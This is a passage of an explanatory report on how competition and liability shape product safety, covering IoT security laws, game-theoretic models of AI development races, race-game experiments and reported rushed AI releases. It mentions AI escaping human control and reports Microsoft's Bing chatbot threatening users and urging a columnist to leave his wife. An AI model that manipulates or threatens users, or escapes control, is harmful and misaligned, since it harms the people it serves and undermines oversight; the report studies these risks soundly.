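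Thin margins don't fully explain the insecurity either, because Superbox relayed strangers' traffic even though it sold for $400 rather than $40. Neither thin margins nor a rush to ship explains the malware on Videostrong's boxes. Videostrong was selling access to that malware, so it wouldn't have used an extra six months or $5 per box to remove it.

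## What happened when liability or law moved the cost to vendors

Having to pay for the damage might have made Videostrong's boxes safer, but a wider profit margin would not have. If vendors neglect security because most of the losses fall on others (condition 3), then raising λ, the vendor's share of those losses, should make them more careful. Several governments have now tried to raise it. The oldest evidence comes from banks, which decided how well to protect their customers, though they were not selling software.

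### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Anderson began his 2001 paper with a survey of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud eventually followed. US banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

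The burden of proof works much like λ. Suppose thieves take $1 million a year from a bank's customers, and a precaution costing $100,000 would halve that. If the bank has to refund every victim, the precaution saves it $500,000 in refunds, so it takes the precaution. If only one victim in twenty can prove the bank wrong, the precaution saves it only $25,000 in refunds, so it doesn't.

This explains why US banks had less fraud, but not why they spent less on security. Anderson says they spent more effectively. Presumably a bank that pays for fraud soon learns which precautions reduce it, while a bank that doesn't pay can go on buying useless ones for years. A rise in security spending after a new law would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked.

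The comparison is between countries, not before and after a change in the law, and the countries may have differed in other ways, such as how much card crime they had. Cash machines are also an easy case because the victim notices the missing money and knows which bank to blame. The owner of a website knocked offline by 200,000 hijacked cameras does not know whom to blame and may never have dealt with any of the cameras' makers.

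### Faster patches under legal pressure

There is some statistical evidence that software vendors patch faster when they face legislative pressure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found this in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* using survival analysis, which estimates how likely a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw is to do so in the next period. They concluded that regulation can be an important way to influence vendors.

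Vendors also patched flaws faster when they let attackers read or alter data than when they let attackers shut a system down. The law could explain this, since privacy and accounting laws mostly concern leaks and tampering, or customers may care more about their data than about an hour's outage. Problems that attract lawmakers usually attract journalists and angry customers too, and their pressure could also have led vendors to patch faster.

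But patch times don't measure how secure a product was at release, so testing the ship-first argument also requires evidence from laws that affect products before they are sold.

### The new rules

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | January 2020 | Reasonable security features, and no shared factory password for remote login | No set amount; public prosecutors enforce it |
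| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared or guessable passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated period of security updates | £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 a day |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | 11 December 2027 | No known exploitable flaws at sale, secure default settings, free updates usually for at least five years | The same |
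| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by a defective product, including software, whether or not the vendor was at fault | Whatever the harm comes to |

California's law seems to be a response to Mirai, which spread by trying factory passwords. It requires any device that people can log in to remotely to either have its own unique password or make the owner choose a new one first. The law took effect in 2020, so it may have contributed to the fall in built-in router passwords that Fraunhofer found between then and 2022.

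The US federal government used its buying power instead. *Cyber Value At Risk Model for IoT Ecosystems* (2025) describes a 2020 act that bars agencies from buying connected devices that would stop them from meeting federal security standards, with exceptions for national security, research and devices secured in some other effective way. The act relies on a large buyer's ability to get around condition 2 and does not change λ.

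Device engineers may find the growing number of rules hard to follow. *RTFM* (2024), a paper on the difficulties platform providers create for these engineers, lists six sets of rules across the EU, Britain and the United States but finds little guidance on how to carry out duties such as managing passwords.

The British regime requires very little of manufacturers. In DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology ministry, manufacturers called the requirements generally straightforward, apart from having to state how long updates would last. They only have to state the period, so a maker that promises one year of updates complies as fully as one that promises ten. Makers certify their own products, and nobody else has to test them, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*.

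### What changed in Britain

Britain provides the best data so far on whether such a law works. Just before the rules took effect, DSIT researchers asked 394 manufacturers to take a survey, and 33 did. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply. Of the 33, 58% said all their products already met the rule on reporting flaws, 52% the rule on passwords and 27% the rule on update periods. But when the researchers checked the public information of 70 companies, only about a third had published a way to report flaws. Either manufacturers overstated what they had done, or the more careful ones were more likely to answer.

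*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) continues a yearly check, begun in 2018, of whether makers of popular devices publish a policy telling security researchers how to report a flaw. Anyone can look up whether a company has such a policy, and the paper treats a missing one as a warning sign about the rest of the company's security.

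The share of makers with a policy rose by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. It reached 41% in 2025, slightly above the figure of just under 40% projected from 2022. The share rose by nearly 12 points in 2024, from 24% to 36%, the year the British law took effect. But the 2023 figure was unusually low, down from 27% in 2022, because Panesar and colleagues had just added many new makers to the list. These makers evidently lowered the average, and the law may have helped it recover.

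Panesar and colleagues also compared the most popular makers stocked by shops in Britain, where the law applied, with those stocked by shops elsewhere.

| Shops in | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73.3% | 86.4% | 13.1 |
| Other European countries | 61.4% | 77.3% | 15.9 |
| United States | 45.3% | 77.8% | 32.5 |

British shops had the best figures in both years but improved the least. Their smaller improvement is poor evidence that the law had no effect. The British figure for 2024 may already include the law's first effects, and a policy that a maker posts online for British customers also counts for Walmart. In 2025 the researchers also capped the sample at 15 makers per shop. Walmart went from 8 of 29 makers with a policy to 11 of 15, and some of that improvement probably comes from leaving out its less popular brands.

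The most convincing evidence that the law had an effect comes from individual companies. Between the two years, 20 makers that had no policy adopted one with timelines for dealing with reports, as the British law requires. Some new policies mention the law by name, which strongly suggests that it influenced them.

The companies of most concern in the ship-first argument have changed the least. Of the 68 makers that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025, only 16 had a policy. Panesar and colleagues also found a vehicle GPS tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name, and fines can't deter a maker that the authorities can't identify.

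These are all counts of web pages. They don't measure what matters to future victims of Mirai, which is how many devices now ship with unique passwords and how many receive a patch when they need one.

### Large fines that nobody has had to pay

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the British rules. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments that year, checked more than 200 disclosure policies and helped companies fix problems. OPSS describes this work as "building evidence for future enforcement".

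None of the enforcement actions that OPSS listed for October 2025 to March 2026 were under the device-security law. The only networking product on the list is an Ethernet cable, which OPSS banned because it burned too easily. OPSS has so far preferred to give advice on device security, though it acts firmly on other products. After inspecting 28 makers of toughened glass, it issued nine notices prohibiting sales.

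A maker's behaviour depends on its expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The hypothetical camera maker from the previous section would have to pay an engineer $200,000 a year to keep its cameras patched. If it thinks it has one chance in a thousand of a $10 million fine each year, its expected fine is $10,000 a year. That is enough to make it write a disclosure policy and perhaps give each camera its own password, but far too little to make it hire the engineer.

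This may be why the cheap measures are spreading. It also means the results would probably be worse if the British law required something expensive and OPSS enforced it the same way.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes the expensive duties that the EU will impose on manufacturers from December 2027. Manufacturers must release products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, track the software components inside them, fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. National authorities will be able to take products off the market.

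This rule restricts the decision to ship more than any other in the table. A vendor that knows of an exploitable flaw in a new version will have to fix it before releasing that version, even if a rival is a month behind. The five-year rule will also require vendors to keep patching models they no longer sell.

It is too early to know whether these rules make vendors repair flaws faster, because the reporting duties have applied only since September 2026 and the main duties are still a year away. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. If disclosure makes vendors patch faster, as Arora, Krishnan and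 their co-authors found, compulsory reports might too. But these reports go to the authorities and not straight to the public, so the pressure could be weaker.

A provision in force since 2 August 2026 aligns the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, but the December 2027 start date has not changed so far.

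Many vendors appear unprepared for the Cyber Resilience Act. In November 2026 the European Commission announced that the first technical standard had been published and that more than 30 others were being developed (*First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). Vendors have about 13 months left to comply and don't yet know in detail what most of the standards will require. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the survey came from the Linux Foundation and a partner organisation.

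### Liability to the people harmed

Fines go to the state, whereas liability makes the vendor pay its victims. This raises λ directly and doesn't depend on a regulator noticing the problem.

The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985. A 2024 directive revised them to cover software and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put the changes into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

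That limit excludes most of the losses discussed here. The victims of Mirai and later botnets mostly lost money, and the directive would give them no claim for it against a camera maker, so λ stays close to zero for the typical DDoS attack. The directive will matter much more for products such as cars, door locks and medical devices, where a security flaw can injure someone.

Anderson reported in 2001 that Varian had proposed making the operators of the networks that the traffic comes from pay for the damage those attacks cause. The operators would then either press their customers to clean up their machines or supply the protective software themselves. Internet providers' role in the cleanup after Mirai suggests that this could work. None of the laws in the table takes this approach.

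The United States considered software liability and then moved away from it. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would have given vendors that developed their software securely some protection from lawsuits. Congress passed no such law before the administration left office. In January 2025 Joe Biden ordered officials to write rules requiring companies that sell software to the government to submit evidence of secure development. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew an older rule that made agencies collect assurances of secure development, and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers. American vendors never faced the liability proposed in 2023, so there is no effect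 to measure.

Britain may still change its own rules. The government has asked the Law Commission, which advises it on legal reform, to fully review product liability. The law firm CMS reported that a consultation was planned for the second half of 2026.

### The case against these laws

Small companies complain most about cost, which they have to spread over fewer sales. If a camera model needs its own engineer for five years, that costs $20 per camera for a maker that sells 50,000, ten times its profit on each, but only $1 per camera for a maker that sells a million. The title of a 2026 German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten*, calls for a slimmer act and relief for mid-sized firms. The European Commission has so far responded with guidance for businesses of all sizes, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support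 timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

If a $30 camera is only profitable because nobody patches it, its price leaves out losses that fall on other people, and it should cost more or leave the market. But the rule would also drive out a small maker that tests its cameras carefully and rarely needs to patch them, which is a real loss. Small makers could avoid some of the cost by sharing firmware that one supplier maintains.

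The UK law applied to every product still on sale, including stock already in warehouses when it took effect. British manufacturers complained about this, and some expected to scrap goods or sell them abroad. The EU's main duties avoid this problem by applying only to products placed on the market from December 2027, but as a result older insecure devices will stay in use for years.

Open-source authors have even less money than small firms. Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project couldn't have paid a fine of any size. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly spares such people. Organisations that support open-source projects have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in development, and the act's fines don't apply to them. A company that builds a free library into its product is responsible for the library's flaws. This gives thousands of companies a reason to pay for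 checking they used to leave to others, although each can still hope that another will pay first.

Critics also expect box-ticking, and some has already happened. Mondaq's *The UK PSTI regime implementation challenges faced by companies* describes companies that rushed to comply with the British rules but took steps that didn't make their products compliant. Tefal printed a link to its disclosure policy in its manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. Panesar and colleagues found that many new policies were in neither of the two places where researchers are told to look, and some were in the legal section of the website. Six policies forbid researchers to publish what they find.

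Still, some checklist requirements are useful. A unique password on each camera would have kept out the original Mirai, but it would not protect against a manufacturer that installs malware itself, as Videostrong did. A checklist written after one attack may therefore do little to prevent the next one.

The laws could slow repair, because a vendor under attack now has to write to the authorities in the same 24 hours in which its engineers are trying to understand the flaw. The reports also give officials in several countries details of unpatched flaws, and secrets shared that widely tend to leak. However, the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, the first warning can be short, and the national team that receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances.

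A worse problem may be that the reporting period starts only when the vendor becomes aware of the attack. A vendor that doesn't monitor its products has nothing to report, and one that doesn't test them before release has fewer "known" vulnerabilities. The act requires vendors to test their products regularly, but someone has to check that they do.

Vendors will assess most products themselves. Higher-risk products such as firewalls and smart cards need assessment by an independent body, but the manufacturer chooses and pays that body. Anderson criticised the same arrangement in the Common Criteria. He contrasted it with the Orange Book, an older American scheme in which the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. A later European scheme let the vendor pay, and the Common Criteria copied it. Laboratories needed a licence, and the fear of losing it was supposed to keep them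 honest. Anderson thought the lack of real punishment for bad evaluations probably contributed to the scheme's failures.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can withdraw a product and fine its maker even if the paperwork is in order, a safeguard that a purely voluntary certificate lacks. To do that, they have to test products themselves. The EU already has security rules for wireless devices, but *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) states that the question of how to check compliance is "neither openly addressed nor solved". In Britain, the DSIT researchers counted 1,024 connected products without covering the whole market, and OPSS assesses a little over 100 a year.

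Anderson also warned that a certificate can leave the user worse off. If someone forges your digital signature, you might persuade a court to let your experts examine the system that produced it, but the court may be less willing once the system has an official certificate. The revised Product Liability Directive helps the user by letting a court order the company to hand over evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case.

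## Models and experiments on racing among AI developers

Companies that train and release large AI models also race each other. Competition may lead them to cut safety work (the testing and training that keep a model from doing harm) before release, as software vendors cut security work. This is condition 5 with safety in place of security. But the best-known theoretical models of this problem resemble models of arms races and patent races, which end when one side finishes first, more than models of software markets.

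### One prize and one chance of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

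A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to µ, which determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which hardly matters if µ is 10 but decides the race if µ is 0.1.

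Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5 and e is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.8, and both know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.7, and B could win by choosing 0.05. B would prefer the resulting 5% chance of success to letting A win, which it values at nothing. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, where B can't get ahead even with no precautions. A then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

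In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to 1. If e were 0.5, A could choose 0.8. B could still win by cutting its safety below 0.4, but it would do no better than by letting A succeed.

If each team knows only its own capability, then in this example's equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose 0.75 and the chance is 25%. More knowledge therefore makes disaster more likely in this race. But if B's capability were only 0.2, A's lead would be 1, and a fully informed A could take every precaution and still win. Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer if the rival is far behind and more dangerous if it is close.

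The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived average over all the capabilities the teams might have. With µ at 1.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity lowers the chance of disaster in every column, and adding teams usually raises it. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it risks less by cutting its own safety. Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. With the importance of capability (µ) at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks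 in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. In the model, each team also chooses only once and cannot react to its rivals.

### Should developers know how far their rivals have got?

Later models give different results about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where the winner depends partly on luck. A parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. A side whose score is ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20.

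When luck matters a lot, a close rival is less of a reason to abandon precautions, because cutting them improves the chance of winning only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that under these conditions a race is safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. They give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which hurried partly because nobody knew how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. When small leads are decisive, the opposite holds, as in the older model, and the race is more dangerous if both sides know each other's capabilities.

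They also considered a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Such a race is more dangerous, because each side bears the burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them. A market in which several companies release powerful models is closer to this case than to one where only the winner can cause a disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its latest progress until it deploys a product gains more from speeding up, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and does the same.

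The two views are compatible. A team that chooses once can use information only to decide how hard to race, while a firm that can respond later can also use it to check whether its rival is still holding back. The second situation seems more realistic for AI companies, which release models repeatedly and can change their plans between releases. However, a company that believes one particular model will decide everything may act as if it can choose only once.

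### Does a greater danger make them stop?

Firms that would themselves suffer from a disaster have a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh found that such firms always race if the danger is low enough. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At high levels, only restraint can last.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20%. If two firms race side by side, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and both firms slow to that pace, their profits grow by 5%. By the model's formula, both firms are better off holding back once the effective risk from racing exceeds 5% a year. But the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that is level with a racing rival would lose profits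 by stopping without making itself any safer. A firm with a clear lead can reduce the danger on its own, and will do so if the danger is great enough.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model, a worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy an AI that isn't worth its risks. The model assumes that the winner gets a huge prize and anyone who comes later gets little, so a firm that holds back gives up the prize and may suffer the catastrophe anyway.

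Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. They found that as more firms join, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. They also found that above a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

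Racing can be rational for each firm. A company worth $100 billion might believe that its rivals have a 40% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company. If it stays out of the race, it expects to lose $40 billion. Joining raises the chance of disaster to 42% but gives the company a 20% chance of a $60 billion prize, so it expects to lose $30 billion. Every company can reason like this and still wish that none of them were racing. Bueno de Mesquita, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, suggested that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company would remove the pressure to keep up.

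In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company can start a slowdown by making a credible promise of caution, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points to an obstacle. In its model, when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they also can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give in.

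Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how a common rule would affect a race between AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three companies race in the model, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If the companies may instead still race but must each use 25% of their computing power for safety, up from 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

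Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. That competition explains much of the speed is therefore to be expected. If catastrophe at full speed is only 25% likely, the share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest drops from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

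The common rule would also require companies to nearly halt capability research. According to the model's formula, halving the share of computing power that goes to this research delays arrival by only about four months, because the supply of computing power keeps doubling. To delay arrival from 18 months to 69, the companies would have to cut that share from 50% to about 0.06%. It is hard to imagine competing companies agreeing to such a cut or anyone checking that they complied.

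### When safety brings in business

In most of these models, safety slows a developer down and never attracts customers, so competition can hardly encourage it. In the software models where competition improves security, such as Arce's, it does so because users can move to the safer platform.

Some models of AI development include customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which teams sell products over many rounds. A team that ignores safety moves faster and gains market share, but the public may find out, and then nobody adopts its product. In one version of this kind of game, a careless team that isn't exposed earns 2.4 a round against a careful rival, while two careful teams earn 1 each. Carelessness remains more profitable unless the chance of exposure in each round is at least 58%, even without counting the prize at the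 end. Condition 2 therefore matters here too, because fear of losing customers is a weak safeguard if they seldom learn which developer cut corners.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a stronger case for competition. It models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer.

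Suppose two agencies sell trips with a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra safety training for its chatbot lowers an agency's cost per sale from 0.40 to 0.35, where 1 is the most that any customer would pay. Tsoy's profit formula implies that if only one agency trains its chatbot, it earns 30% more before paying for the training, and its rival earns 11% less. If both train their chatbots, each earns only 17% more before paying for the training. Each agency counts the customers it takes from the other as a gain, so competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. De Cornière and Taylor's advertising-funded firms overinvested in security for the same reason.

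The developer has a weaker incentive. It can charge the agencies more for a safer AI model, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it adds, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's model covers accidents common enough for a firm to notice and pay for, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The main version has only one developer, and the competition that improves safety is between its customers, so it is weak evidence about rivalry between developers.

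Splitting the work between a developer and its customers also complicates regulation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a similar model to show that a low minimum standard can make products less safe, presumably because one company does less when it knows the law will make the other do more. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the older model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. But a strict standard in Tsoy's model lowers profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

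In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), well-designed liability deters firms from deploying unsafe AI, because only the firm that deploys it has to pay. A greater shared catastrophe doesn't deter them, because it would hurt a firm whether or not that firm had caused it. But no company can pay more than it has. If a disaster would destroy a developer worth $1 trillion and cost everyone else $99 trillion, the developer's share of the losses, λ, is 0.01, and no court could raise it afterwards. According to the paper, liability for small accidents could partly address this problem, because small accidents and catastrophes may come from the same failure to control an AI. A company that fears paying for small accidents may therefore hold back a model that could also have caused a catastrophe.

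### What people do in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play two companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The game ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

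The 338 people in the main analysis played Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a separate gamble, would affect how often they played Unsafe, but the results supported neither prediction.

The payoffs help to explain why so many people took such large risks. This table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both players stuck to one choice throughout:

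| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, the players do best if both stay Safe, but a player who expects the rival to play Unsafe does better by playing Unsafe too. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole race, and even at a maximum risk of 90% it adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of losing everything. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Raising the maximum risk hardly changes the advantage of being slightly less careful than the other player.

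After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so; in one analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In the type of analysis planned in advance, which accounts for such differences, the comparable estimate was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

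The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind played Unsafe more often only after rounds in which both players had been Safe, and the statistical significance of this effect depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes carelessness, because everyone in it had a rival. A direct test of condition 5 would have some people develop the technology alone for a similar reward. The setback hurt only the winner, so players never had to decide how much danger to impose on others. The behavior of people playing for £2 is also only a rough guide to that of executives who have billions at stake and answer to colleagues, lawyers and regulators.

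### Language models and role-play

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and people 56%. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

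These figures don't show which models are safer. Pham and colleagues tested whether another, much smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the code letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe also affected its choices, although the game was the same. The larger models may well have understood the game better, but the test didn't cover them.

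Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear more directly on condition 5. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. These trials were exploratory and used two small models, so they neither support nor refute the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

Role-playing exercises can include much more of the real world, such as governments and negotiations. In Intelligence Rising, a game that has run for several years, participants play the leaders of AI companies and states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players, who mostly come from the United States and Europe, are much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, but that their confidence may not make the portrayal accurate. Players have also come to know more about AI risk over the years,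 which steers the game towards the hard parts of racing and coordination. Such exercises are useful for discovering moves that a simple model leaves out, but they are poor evidence of how often real companies would make those moves, because players who expect a race are likely to act as if they are in one.

### How the assumptions differ from those about software

| Condition | Typical model of software vendors | Typical model of an AI race |
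|---|---|---|
| 1. Being early wins lasting market share | Each month of delay costs some sales | The first to finish takes most or all of the prize |
| 2. Buyers can't see or won't pay for security or safety | Varies, and often decides the result | There are usually no buyers |
| 3. Most losses fall on others | The vendor pays a fraction of the losses | Everyone suffers, including the developer |
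| 4. Repair after release works well enough | The vendor can issue patches | Nobody can undo the disaster |
| 5. Competition reduces work before release | The models disagree | Most models agree that it does |

The race models agree about condition 5 largely because of their assumptions about the first two conditions. If the winner takes everything and nobody pays for safety, a rival can only make a developer hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout the race instead of competing for a single prize, and they can show restraint without regulation if the danger is great enough. Tsoy adds customers who bear the losses from accidents, and competition between developers then increases spending on safety.

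Condition 4 works in the opposite direction from the software argument. A software vendor ships early because it expects to repair the product later. In a race model, a developer ships early despite knowing that a disaster could not be repaired, because the prize is large enough to justify the risk. Better repair methods would therefore make early release more attractive to a software vendor but would not slow this kind of race.

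The assumptions that fit depend on the harm. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice is much like a buggy program, because customers complain, the developer retrains it, and sales continue. An AI that escapes human control matches the disaster in the race models. The same testing before release may catch both problems, so a developer could have a good commercial reason to test for bad advice and still stop well before it had ruled out a loss of control.

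## The record of AI releases since 2023

Real releases are a better test of the race models than a game played for £2, but outsiders rarely learn why a company chose its launch date. The public record is mainly press leaks, written policies, a few cancelled launches and the companies' own explanations.

### Releases under pressure

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the first users on 7 February 2023, a day after Google had announced a rival called Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know the company had made Google dance. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened some users and urged Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft replied that long conversations could confuse the model and that the only way to improve such a product was to let people use it. It then limited conversations to five turns.

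That April, the *New York Times* reported on an internal e-mail by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that it would be a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later". His argument matches conditions 1 and 4. The e-mail shows that someone senior was making the ship-first argument during the race, but it doesn't show how Microsoft set its launch dates.

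In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that May, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like a race but could be a coincidence.

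In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's next model, o3, compared with six months for testers of GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made it more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The Decoder connected the reports with the new safety framework that OpenAI published four days later. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that the company now improved its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

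OpenAI's reply has some merit, because faster testing justifies a shorter testing period. In the formula for the best release date, doubling the speed of testing (k) from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the best delay from 10.1 months to 6.4 for a vendor that bears all the losses. The expected losses remaining at release also fall, from $8 million to $4 million. Testing time alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. But automated tests mostly look for problems that people have already thought of, and one GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing.

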